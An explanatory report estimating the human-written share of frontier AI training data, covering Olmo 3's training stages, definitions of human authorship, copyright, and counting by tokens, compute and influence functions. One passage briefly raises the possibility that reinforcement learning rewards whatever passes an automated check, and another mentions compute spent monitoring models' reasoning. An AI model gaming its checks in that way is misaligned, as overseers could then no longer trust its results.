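# How Much of Frontier AI Training Data Is Written by Humans and How Much Is Generated by Models

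## How language models are trained and where their data come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns to predict from examples, not from rules that people write down. Until about 2022, nearly all of these examples were written by people, in sources such as web pages, books, encyclopedia entries and computer code. Since then, developers have added more and more text written by other language models. Nobody outside the companies knows the human-written share of the strongest current models' training, meaning the fraction that consists of text written by people. This is partly because developers publish little about their data and partly because the answer depends on what one counts.

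A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. "Dog" is usually one token, while "unforgettable" may be three. The training corpus is the text a model is trained on, for example English Wikipedia plus a few billion web pages. During training, the model processes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the corpus contains "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and grows as p shrinks. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly, and moves on to the next stretch. A model gets the lowest average loss over the whole corpus when its probabilities match what the writers tended to write next,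 so in a fairly literal sense it imitates the people who wrote the corpus.

### One model from start to finish

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, discloses its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models and the data used in each stage. The table covers the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons in writing before it answers. This model is small by late-2026 standards, and leading companies may train theirs differently. Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size, was trained on about six times as many tokens.

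| Stage | Amount | Who or what produced the words |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Mostly people |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, run twice | Models for a little over half, people for most of the rest |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Two thirds the mid-training mixture again, one third long academic documents, some with synthetic additions |
| Supervised examples | 2.25 million examples | Prompts from people and models, answers from two other models |
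| Preference pairs | 200,000 pairs | Prompts from people and models, answers from two other models |
| Reinforcement learning | 768,000 attempts | Olmo 3 itself |

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. About 76% of the pretraining mixture is web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Academic PDFs make up almost 14% and code from GitHub about 7%. Most of the rest is mathematical web pages and papers, and Wikipedia makes up 0.04% of the mixture. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing spam, fragments, non-English pages and duplicates.

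Ettinger and colleagues describe this mixture as natural data, and people did write most of it. But the web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it must contain some model-written pages, and these aren't labeled. The team also used a classifier to score each document for quality, then dropped the low scorers and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The classifier learned from examples of good text that included logs of people talking to chatbots, so model-written text influenced which human-written text the model was trained on most often.

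Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a much smaller, hand-picked mixture, with a larger share of text written by models. About 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens come from sources the team labels synthetic. Some 5 billion of those come from Flan, a collection that fills fixed templates with existing test questions and needs no language model. Most of the remaining synthetic tokens are model-generated data, meaning training text whose words an AI model produced. The simplest kind is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document but keeps its content. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a one-sentence example. The source text reports that California generated about 285 TWh of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar. The rephrased text begins "California's grid produced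 roughly 285 terawatt-hours in 2019" and then puts solar at close to 20%.

Olmo 3's mid-training data includes a good deal of model-written text. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote mathematical web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and an older Qwen model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The team also included about 32 billion tokens of ordinary web pages and PDFs so that the mixture would not differ too much from the pretraining data. The model's combined score on the team's mathematics tests rose from 48.4 after 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining to 69.7 after mid-training, which was much shorter. The team did two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting models.

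After these stages, the model continues documents well but has had little training in answering as an assistant. Post-training provides this, beginning with supervised examples that each pair a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. People wrote some of Olmo 3's prompts, including about 76,000 from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots, and 6,600 from OpenAssistant, an earlier collection of conversations. The answers come from two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and training Olmo 3 on QwQ's solutions to mathematics problems is a typical example.

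Most of what the student copies in this case is reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A model asked for 17 × 6 might write "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and together they make 102. To check, 20 × 6 is 120, minus 18 is 102" before replying "102". Real traces run to thousands of tokens. A student can pick up more than problem-solving from them, and the Olmo team evidently expected this, because it deleted answers that named other developers or in which the writer claimed to be another model. It also deleted traces that reflected Chinese political values and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity.

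The next step uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Developers previously used such pairs mainly to bring a model closer to human values and preferences. For Olmo 3, no person compared the answers. The preferred answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size, because the team assumed the larger model would nearly always do better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable relative to the rejected kind. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter development model simply to imitate the preferred answers, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers raised it to 72.9.

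In reinforcement learning (RL), the last stage, the model learns from its own attempts at a problem instead of copying existing text. It writes eight attempts, and a checking program scores each one. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the average score of the eight. If two attempts are right (score 1) and six are wrong (score 0), the average is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the team discards the group.

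For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it runs tests. Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so Qwen3 32B scores each response from 0 to 1. The run lasted 750 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of 768,000 attempts. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so Olmo 3 learned from well over 7 billion tokens of its own writing in this stage. Humans contributed only some of the problems and reference answers, and the design of the checks.

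### How the mixture changed

OpenAI's early GPT models, up to GPT-3 in 2020, learned from human text and were best at tasks that people write about a lot. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on the history of training data, models of that generation were good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries but incapable of coding, mathematics and basic reasoning, for which the web had few good examples. OpenAI then spent heavily on human annotators to make its models converse well. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, other developers collected ChatGPT's conversations and trained their own models on them, which gave those models much of the same conversational ability without the annotators.

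In 2023 Microsoft researchers tried using generated text earlier, in pretraining. Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly on model-written textbooks, solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, which by Tramel's account rivalled models ten times its size. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* (2026), an essay by a practitioner at Pleias, a company that builds synthetic datasets, describes the 30 billion training tokens of its successor, Phi-1.5, as wholly synthetic. An open imitation called Cosmo-1B soon followed. Both teams later mixed web text back in. According to the essay, they did so because developers who write a corpus from scratch aim at the standard tests and miss abilities that users take for granted but no test measures. Unfiltered human writing covers those abilities more or less by accident. By Phi-4, at the end of 2024, the synthetic share was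 about 40%.

Rephrasing avoided the problem, since a developer who rewrites web text does not have to list everything a model should know. It is also cheap to scale. Tramel traces the growth from a few billion generated tokens in 2023 to 1.9 trillion in Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token corpus that NVIDIA released in 2024, and to "trillions" in the data for Qwen3 a year later. Demand also contributed to this growth, because developers want more tokens than before, the stock of human text is limited, and training on the same text more than about four times adds little.

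Reasoning training came last, with OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), which learned to produce long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed that smaller models could gain much of the same ability through distillation from R1 alone. The Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 2025 as the year the whole industry rebuilt its training around reasoning. Developers also began to generate records of models using software tools on long tasks, as hardly any human-written examples of such records existed. Vintage Data cites MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model trained on 100,000 programming environments.

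The order of the stages has since become less tidy. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model trains on its own solutions, written with many different strategies, before RL. This puts the model's own writing into a stage that did not exist a few years earlier. With 64 tries per problem, the best version solved an average of 48.1% of problems across several benchmarks, a modest gain over the 44.2% for RL alone.

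### Why the share matters

A program that predicts human text well has to capture something about the people who wrote it. A nervous student and a retired surgeon would word the same question about chest pain differently, and a model that can infer which of them is writing will predict the next words better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many speakers in its corpus, and that post-training then assembles an assistant from fragments of them. If so, the assistant's values would come largely from whatever those fragments contain, including things its developers never intended.

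The best-known version is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It proposes that a user talking to an AI assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story. On this view, a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. The paper therefore recommends reasoning about such systems partly in human terms. The idea would explain some odd behaviour. For example, Claude once told staff that it would bring them their snacks itself, wearing a blazer and tie, according to Anthropic's plainer summary, *The persona selection model*.

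Some evidence is consistent with this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched Olmo 3's internal activity for directions corresponding to four character traits. The directions were present after 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens, and most could still be used to steer the model's behaviour after post-training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits when acting as assistants. Together, the results suggest that characters form early and that human ones can influence the assistant. But neither experiment varied the human-written share of the corpus, which is the quantity at issue here.

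The human-written share is of interest because of a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that a model trained to imitate people will, to some degree, reason and value as people do. These inherited tendencies are called the "human prior". The second is that this expectation weakens as training moves away from human text. The first part could be true and the second false. QwQ-32B wrote many of the answers that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate, but QwQ had itself learned from a great deal of human writing, and it may have passed on human tendencies along with the mathematics. Or the early trillions of tokens may fix a model's character so firmly that later training barely changes it. It is also possible that a comparatively short run of reinforcement learning undoes more than its token count suggests, because it rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not a person would have thought of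 it. Deciding between these possibilities requires experiments on which values and habits pass from one model to the next, and a count of how much human text is left in the training data.

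## What counts as human-written

Olmo 3's developers labeled Flan's templated test questions synthetic, although people had written them. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, instead defines synthetic data as anything artificially generated rather than collected from real events or human annotators. This definition includes text from methods older than language models, such as back-translation, in which a program translates a person's sentence into another language and back to reword it slightly.

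"Human-written" can refer to who chose the words or to where the information came from. In a diary, both the words and the information come from the diarist. If a model rewrites the diary, the wording comes from the model but the information still comes from the diarist.

Under a strict rule, a text is human-written if a person composed its words. Copying doesn't change this, so a scanned novel is still human-written. Under a loose rule, a text counts as human-written if its particular facts, arguments or story came from a person or from something a person wrote.

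The loose rule needs a limit, because every language model learned from human text and almost anything a model writes could be traced back to people. A usable version counts only the sources the model received for the task, such as the page it was rephrasing, and excludes what it learned in training. Human documents have sources too. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) gives the example of computer code that implements an idea from a research paper. Tracing a document to its nearest source is enough.

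### Wording and content

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HART, a set of test texts built around the distinction between content and expression. It contains human texts, human texts polished by a model, AI texts, and AI texts reworked to sound more human. The paper's example of content is "the sun rises in the east", which stays the same whether it is written as news or as verse. Training data need more categories than HART has, because ordinary programs produce some of the text and some of the information.

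| | Content from a human source | Content from a language model | Content from a program or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person chose the words** | A novel, a forum post | A student's summary of a chatbot's answer | An engineer's account of a crash log |
| **A model chose the words** | A rephrased web page, a machine translation | A textbook chapter written from a topic title | A model's explanation of a failed test |
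| **A program produced the words** | A person's sentence with synonyms swapped in at random | A chatbot's answer with synonyms swapped in at random | Compiler output, generated arithmetic |

The strict rule counts the top row as human-written, and the loose rule counts the left-hand column. The student's summary of a chatbot's answer is human-written only under the strict rule, so the loose rule, despite its name, excludes some text that the strict rule includes.

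Some evidence suggests that wording and content leave separate traces in a text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on HART and grouped its scores in two ways. When they grouped texts by who wrote the first draft, a random AI-drafted text scored higher than a random human-drafted one about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they grouped texts by whose wording was final, the figure was only 65.5%. Among edited texts alone, the detector scored the AI-drafted text higher about 77% of the time, so editing hides part of the origin.

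*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how clauses relate to each other in HART's texts. People more often attributed claims to someone, while models more often elaborated on what they had just written. Both patterns remained after editing. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same mix of relations, human texts scored 0.92 against their polished versions and 0.84 against AI texts on the same subject. AI texts scored 0.95 against their humanized versions. Rewording evidently preserves much of the first draft's structure, though these gaps are small and a draft's structure is not quite the same thing as its information.

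### Nine hard cases

| Case | Strict rule: did a person compose the words? | Loose rule: does the content come from a human source? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that a model rephrased | No | Yes |
| A machine translation of a human text | No | Yes |
| A scanned book that a model corrected | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-drafted essay that a person edited | Only the editor's words | Only what the editor added |
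| Code that a programmer accepted from an AI assistant | No | Mostly no |
| A user's prompt with the model's reply | The prompt only | The prompt, and any reply that reworks text in it |
| A model's solution that a paid expert approved | No | No |
| Compiler output inside an agent transcript | No | No |
| Procedurally generated arithmetic | No | No |

Several of these are matters of degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measures this with an "edit ratio", which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Correcting "She walk to the station every morning" to "She walks to the station every morning" changes one word in seven, a ratio of 0.14. Changing it to "Each morning she goes to the station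 on foot" takes five edits, and the longer version has nine words, so the ratio is 0.56. The ratio measures only changes in wording, so a French translation would score close to 1 even though its content would be the same.

The translation therefore fails the strict rule. The model chose the French words, as a human translator would, even though someone else wrote the original.

When a model changes "tbe" to "the" in a scanned book, it restores what the author wrote, but if it guesses at an illegible paragraph, the guessed words are the model's own. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores AI editing as the proportion of words affected multiplied by the average size of the change. Light changes to 60% of the words (0.6 × 0.2) and heavy changes to 15% (0.15 × 0.8) therefore both give 0.12. In the paper's tests, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" barely changed the score.

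A person who edits a model's essay and replaces a fifth of the words has written a fifth of the text. The loose rule counts no more of it as human-written unless the editor also added facts or arguments. It would be a mistake to put this essay in the same half-human category as a human draft that a model polished. Shan and colleagues found that human drafts edited by AI stayed much closer in style to human writing than to AI writing.

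Code is harder to classify under the loose rule. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. The programmer supplies the purpose, but the method, variable names and error handling come from the model. If the programmer had pasted in a detailed design, the content would be largely human. In either case, the programmer adds no content by accepting the code.

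A paid expert who chooses one of eight solutions is not its writer, though the choice can matter a great deal to what a model learns. The choice conveys at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), while the solution may be thousands of tokens long. If the expert rewrites a faulty step, the expert is the writer of that step.

Agent transcripts, the records of models using software tools, have to be split up before anyone can classify them. Vintage Data mentions Toucan, a collection of 1.5 million such transcripts built on nearly 500 real tool servers. A single transcript can contain a user's request, the model's reasoning, a web page that a person wrote and an error message from a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The error message has a small human element, since a developer wrote the fixed phrase "missing semicolon", but the compiler detected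 the error in this particular file and generated the message reporting it on line 40.

Procedural data come from an ordinary program, not a language model. A line such as "47 × 83 = 3901" has no human writer and no human source, although a person wrote the program that produced it. Word problems are harder to classify. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus from Pleias whose arithmetic section puts new numbers into about 3,000 problem templates. If a person wrote the story around the numbers, that wording is human, but it repeats in every copy.

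### How far the share can move

A hypothetical corpus has ten parts of equal length, made up of the nine cases above and one part of ordinary web pages that people wrote. The assumptions for the mixed parts are that editors replaced a fifth of the words in the essays and supplied the content of those words, that prompts make up a tenth of the chat logs and the model answered them from what it had learned in training, and that programmers supplied none of the content of the code.

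Under the strict rule, the web pages and scanned books count in full, the essays count for 0.2 of a part and the chat logs for 0.1. The human share is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 10, or 23%. The loose rule adds the rephrased pages and the translations, which brings the share to 43%. A rule that also counted everything models learned from people in training would include all of the essays, chat logs, code and approved solutions. That would raise the share to 80% and exclude only the compiler output and the arithmetic.

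In a real corpus the gap can be much smaller or much larger. The two rules give nearly the same human share for Olmo 3's pretraining data, because people wrote most of those pages. The gap is much larger for SYNTH, which consists of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its human share is close to zero under the strict rule, but most of it counts as human under the loose rule. The exceptions are sections that did not start from an article, such as the arithmetic and some creative writing.

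The loose rule is a reasonable way to classify a document, but SYNTH also shows that it is a poor way to measure how much human material a corpus contains. SYNTH's source passages contain about 80 million tokens, so the models wrote roughly 1,000 tokens for each human one. The loose rule counts nearly all of that output as human, although the amount of information from people has not grown.

### Which definition suits which purpose

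American copyright law is closest to the strict rule. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), concluded that copyright covers AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, and that writing prompts does not meet this standard. The report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, notes that copyright does not protect ideas or facts, which are much of what the loose rule tracks. It cites a dispute over commissioned software in which the court held that supplying the idea for a program, like supplying the disk, does not make someone its author. In another case, a man who had a printer rescale a set of maps remained their author because the printer followed detailed directions and did not change the substance. By the same reasoning, a book's author would remain its author if a model repaired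 a scan of it.

Courts still require a human author for copyright. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which denied copyright to a work with no human author (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because copyright protection for AI-written code is uncertain, companies that use it now document their engineers' contributions, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*.

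Copyright doesn't match the strict rule exactly, though, because it can also cover a person's creative arrangement of AI output, or a human work that is still perceptible in that output. A model's close rephrasing of a human-written page might therefore contain protected expression even though the model wrote every sentence.

Neither rule alone is a good guide to data quality. The SYNTH team trained a 600-million-parameter model on its corpus and an otherwise identical one on English Wikipedia. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the Wikipedia model was given some extra training in answering questions. By the strict rule, the Wikipedia model should have done better, and by the loose rule the two should have scored about the same, since most of the content in both corpora came from the same encyclopedia. Much of SYNTH's advantage probably comes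 from its format, which is largely questions and reasoned answers.

The loose rule at least separates text that one can check against a source from text that one can't. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and treated rephrased web pages and generated textbooks as different types of data. The strict rule gives both types a human share of zero.

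The strict rule is the better starting point for predicting how a model behaves. Qwen generates every word of a page it rephrases, so training on that page teaches a model to imitate Qwen rather than a person. The loose rule would still count the page as human-written.

But content could carry human tendencies too. After a model tidies up a tenant's complaint about a landlord, the complaint still reflects what the tenant thought worth complaining about. Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of the writer's way of organizing an argument survives as well. So it seems best to keep the cells of the table separate instead of adding them into one share. In the invented corpus, 23% of the text has human wording, 20% has human content in a model's words, 37% has both wording and content from a model, and 20% comes from ordinary programs. The most uncertain part is the 20% in which a model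 reworded human content, because its effect on behaviour depends on how many of the writer's tendencies survive the rewording.

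## Counting by tokens, by computation and by influence

Even after deciding which texts are human-written, the human share depends on whether one counts unique tokens, tokens trained on, computation, or influence on the model's behaviour. A web page that Olmo 3 was trained on seven times could count once or seven times. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate ten attempts and be trained on only one, so the other nine use computing time but never become training text.

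### The formulas

Let H be the number of unique human-written tokens, r the number of times the model trains on each, and G the number of model-generated tokens in ordinary training, each used once. In RL, the model samples S tokens in its own attempts and updates its parameters on U of them.

| Unit | Human share | Result in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | H / (H + G + U) | 56% |
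| Tokens trained on | rH / (rH + G + U) | 71% |
| Computation | 6rH / (6(rH + G + U) + 2S) | 62% |
| Influence on one behaviour | D_H / (D_H + D_G) | Requires an experiment |

In the last row, D_H is how much some behaviour changes when developers remove the human-written text and retrain the model. D_G is how much it changes when they instead remove the generated text, including the model's own attempts.

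The 6 and the 2 in the third row are rules of thumb for counting arithmetic operations. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 4 more to work out how each parameter should change, for a total of 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules to compare stages of training. Only active parameters count, because many large models send each token through a small part of the network. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for any one token. The formula omits the parameter count because it multiplies every term and cancels out, as long as the same model is sampled and trained.

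Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 7.5 trillion human tokens, each seen twice, and on 5 trillion generated tokens. In RL it samples 10 trillion tokens and updates on 1 trillion. Human text then makes up 7.5 of the 13.5 trillion unique tokens (56%) and 15 of the 21 trillion tokens trained on (71%). Training on the human text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the generated text takes 3 × 10²⁴, RL sampling takes 2 × 10²⁴ and RL updates take 0.6 × 10²⁴. Human text therefore accounts for 62% of the total of 14.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

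The human share by computation depends on what is included. If a model of the same size wrote the 5 trillion generated tokens, including the computation used to write them lowers the human share to 58%. If another model of that size instead reads and grades all 10 trillion tokens of attempts, including that computation gives a share of 54%. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides RL computation into sampling, updating and evaluating rewards, and reports that a learned grader uses a noticeable part of the total, while a rule-based check does not.

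Discarding fewer attempts has a larger effect. Shen and colleagues estimate the computation for RL as if the model updates on every attempt. They also include running a frozen copy of the model over each attempt, as a reference that keeps the trained version from drifting too far. The total is 10 operations per parameter per token: 2 for sampling, 2 for the frozen copy and 6 for the update. If the example model were trained this way on all 10 trillion sampled tokens, the human share would be 41% of computation and 50% of tokens trained on.

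Some researchers convert RL into an equivalent amount of ordinary training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides the number of operations used for RL by the number needed to train on one token. In the original example, RL comes to about 4.3 trillion equivalent tokens, although the model updated on only 1 trillion. This conversion is useful when stages overlap. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes mid-training data into the RL updates, so the RL stage may contain human text, and it would be wrong to label the whole stage "generated".

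If RL instead uses as much computation as all the earlier training, the human share of computation falls to 9 / 24, or 37.5%, but the amount of human text stays the same. If the model still updates on a tenth of what it samples, it samples about 46 trillion tokens and trains on 4.6 trillion of them, so the human share of tokens trained on falls only from 71% to 61%. It could therefore be accurate to say that RL used more computation than pretraining, even though humans wrote most of the tokens the model trained on.

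### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published how much computation each stage of training used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. Post-training took 5,000 of those hours, or less than 0.2%. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released a month later, used 147,000 GPU-hours for RL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, puts that at about 5% of the total and adds that computation for post-training has grown dramatically since.

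There are only estimates for the American companies. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, wrote that laboratories were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement had come from post-training alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift. According to the paper, OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 and another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it then quietly retired.

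Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that GPT-5 used less total training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have post-trained a model for longer, but that would have taken more experiments and good post-training data, and the company was short of time. So in mid-2025 RL was probably the main source of OpenAI's improvements while still using less computation than the company's largest pretraining run.

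The estimates for 2026 are much higher. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk by a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, shows SemiAnalysis's estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. If a single model's training had the last quarter's ratio of post-training and RL to pretraining, almost 8 to 1, the human share of computation in the worked example would be about 8%.

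The company-wide estimate understates pretraining's share of the computation behind a typical model, because a company can reuse a base model. Suppose a company pretrains one base for 12 × 10²⁴ operations and makes four products from it, each with 6 × 10²⁴ operations of RL. RL is then two thirds of the company's training computation but only one third of the computation behind any one product. Experiments also distort the estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. The rest went on trial runs, unreleased models, generating synthetic data and other research. We therefore can't tell from company-wide figures how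 much RL went into a particular GPT or Claude model.

GPU-hours and dollars also overstate the operations performed in RL. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL involves so much text generation, which uses chips less efficiently than training. An appendix to their article uses an even lower range for RL. In the worked example, if RL took as much chip time as pretraining but ran at half the efficiency, the human share would be 50% of operations, compared with 37.5% if the two stages performed equal numbers of operations.

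Long tasks also increase the computing RL requires. Lambert shows measurements from a million attempts in one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median mathematics or science attempt took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. He adds that developers increasingly use language models as graders, and that OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Some accounts would count all of this as RL, even though monitoring does not train the model.

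Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the computation for this 2026 coding model went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5. For the previous version, Composer 2, the additional training included a long stretch of next-token prediction on a mixture made up mostly of code. So 85% is an upper limit on RL's share, and the additional training may contain a good deal of human text.

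### Will the RL share keep rising?

Some experimental evidence suggests that a larger budget justifies a larger RL share. Shen and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games, then on generated reasoning traces, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL to find the best way to divide each budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Extra RL could not make up for too little pretraining, but as pretraining increased, each further batch of human games helped less and RL became the better use of the budget.

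*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for larger budgets. In its simplified mathematical model, the best RL share at first rises and then falls. This would make sense if RL also runs into diminishing returns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, success follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The fraction of the possible gain that a model has achieved after C operations of RL is roughly

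1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b),

where C_mid is the amount that brings half the gain and b sets the steepness. If b is 1, nine times C_mid brings 90% of the gain, and getting to 99% takes eleven times as much again. The paper could predict the end of a long run from its early part, so a developer can see the ceiling coming and decide whether a better base model or new tasks would be a better investment.

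None of this gives a reliable forecast for commercial models. Chess has exact answers and a small set of legal moves. Epoch AI notes that there is little public data on how RL scales, and that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The evidence suggests that RL took a few percent of training computation in the first open reasoning models and takes a large share in some models from 2026. RL could plausibly take half of training computation in a current frontier model, but none of the estimates establishes this for any particular one.

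### Influence: what would change without the data

Tokens and operations measure what went into training. The direct way to measure how a piece of data affected the model is leave-out retraining. A researcher trains a model on the full corpus and measures some behaviour, such as how often it apologizes when a user points out an error. The researcher then removes one source, such as a collection of customer service chats, trains a new model in the same way and measures again. The difference between the two measurements is the source's influence on apologizing. The researcher needs several runs of each kind to be sure, because two models trained on the same data in a different random order will also differ a little.

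The result depends on what replaces the missing text. If nothing does, the second model gets less training overall. If other text replaces it, the experiment compares the customer service chats with that text.

This is far too expensive for a large model with thousands of sources, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. The calculation has four steps:

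1. Take the finished model and one training example, and compute the gradient of the loss on that example. The gradient is a list of numbers that show how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly.
2. Compute the gradient for the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a particular apology.
3. Estimate the curvature of the training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the corpus holds each parameter in place. An example has little effect on a parameter that a million other examples pin down.
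4. Combine the three. If a is the behaviour's gradient, b the example's gradient, K the curvature and n the number of training examples, removing the example changes the behaviour's loss by about (a · K⁻¹b) / n. A positive number means that the apology would become less probable without the example.

A model with a single parameter shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose it learns the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12, which is 6. Without the 12, the average would be 4, a change of −2. The influence function estimates this change by subtracting the example from the model's answer, 6 − 12 = −6, and dividing by the number of examples, which gives −1.5. The estimate is too small because it divides by the original four examples instead of the three that remain. With a billion examples, this error would be negligible.

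The error in an influence estimate becomes significant when most of the corpus is removed. Removing both the 6 and the 12 lowers the average by 3, but the estimate is still −1.5, half the true change. Human text made up 71% of the tokens in the worked example, and removing that fraction of the data from this one-parameter model would make the estimate 3.5 times too small. Real language models don't follow this exact rule, but the same problem arises because influence functions estimate the effect of a small change, and removing all human text is a very large one.

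The curvature takes the most computation. For a model with 50 billion parameters, the full table of curvatures would have 2.5 × 10²¹ entries, more than any computer could store. *TiKMiX* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers used a compact approximation in 2023 to apply influence functions to models of that size. *TiKMiX* itself estimates the combined influence of a whole domain of data, such as all the code in a corpus, by adding up gradients instead of treating each document separately. It uses these estimates to adjust the pretraining mixture as the model learns. The same calculation could be used to compare human-written with model-written text if someone had labeled them.

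Influence functions are now common enough to have dedicated software, such as the library that *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents. People hope to use estimates of influence to find the source of a fault, choose better data or pay writers whose work a model relies on. Paying writers this way would require a lot of trust in the estimates.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tested, in controlled experiments on language models, whether influence functions find the training examples that have a given property. On average the top examples were relevant to the query, but they often lacked the property and might instead share another feature with the query that happens to occur alongside it. For example, someone tracing why a model answers French customers politely might find examples that are in French but not polite. The results also varied with the size of the model and the approximation used, so findings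 from a small model may not hold for a large one.

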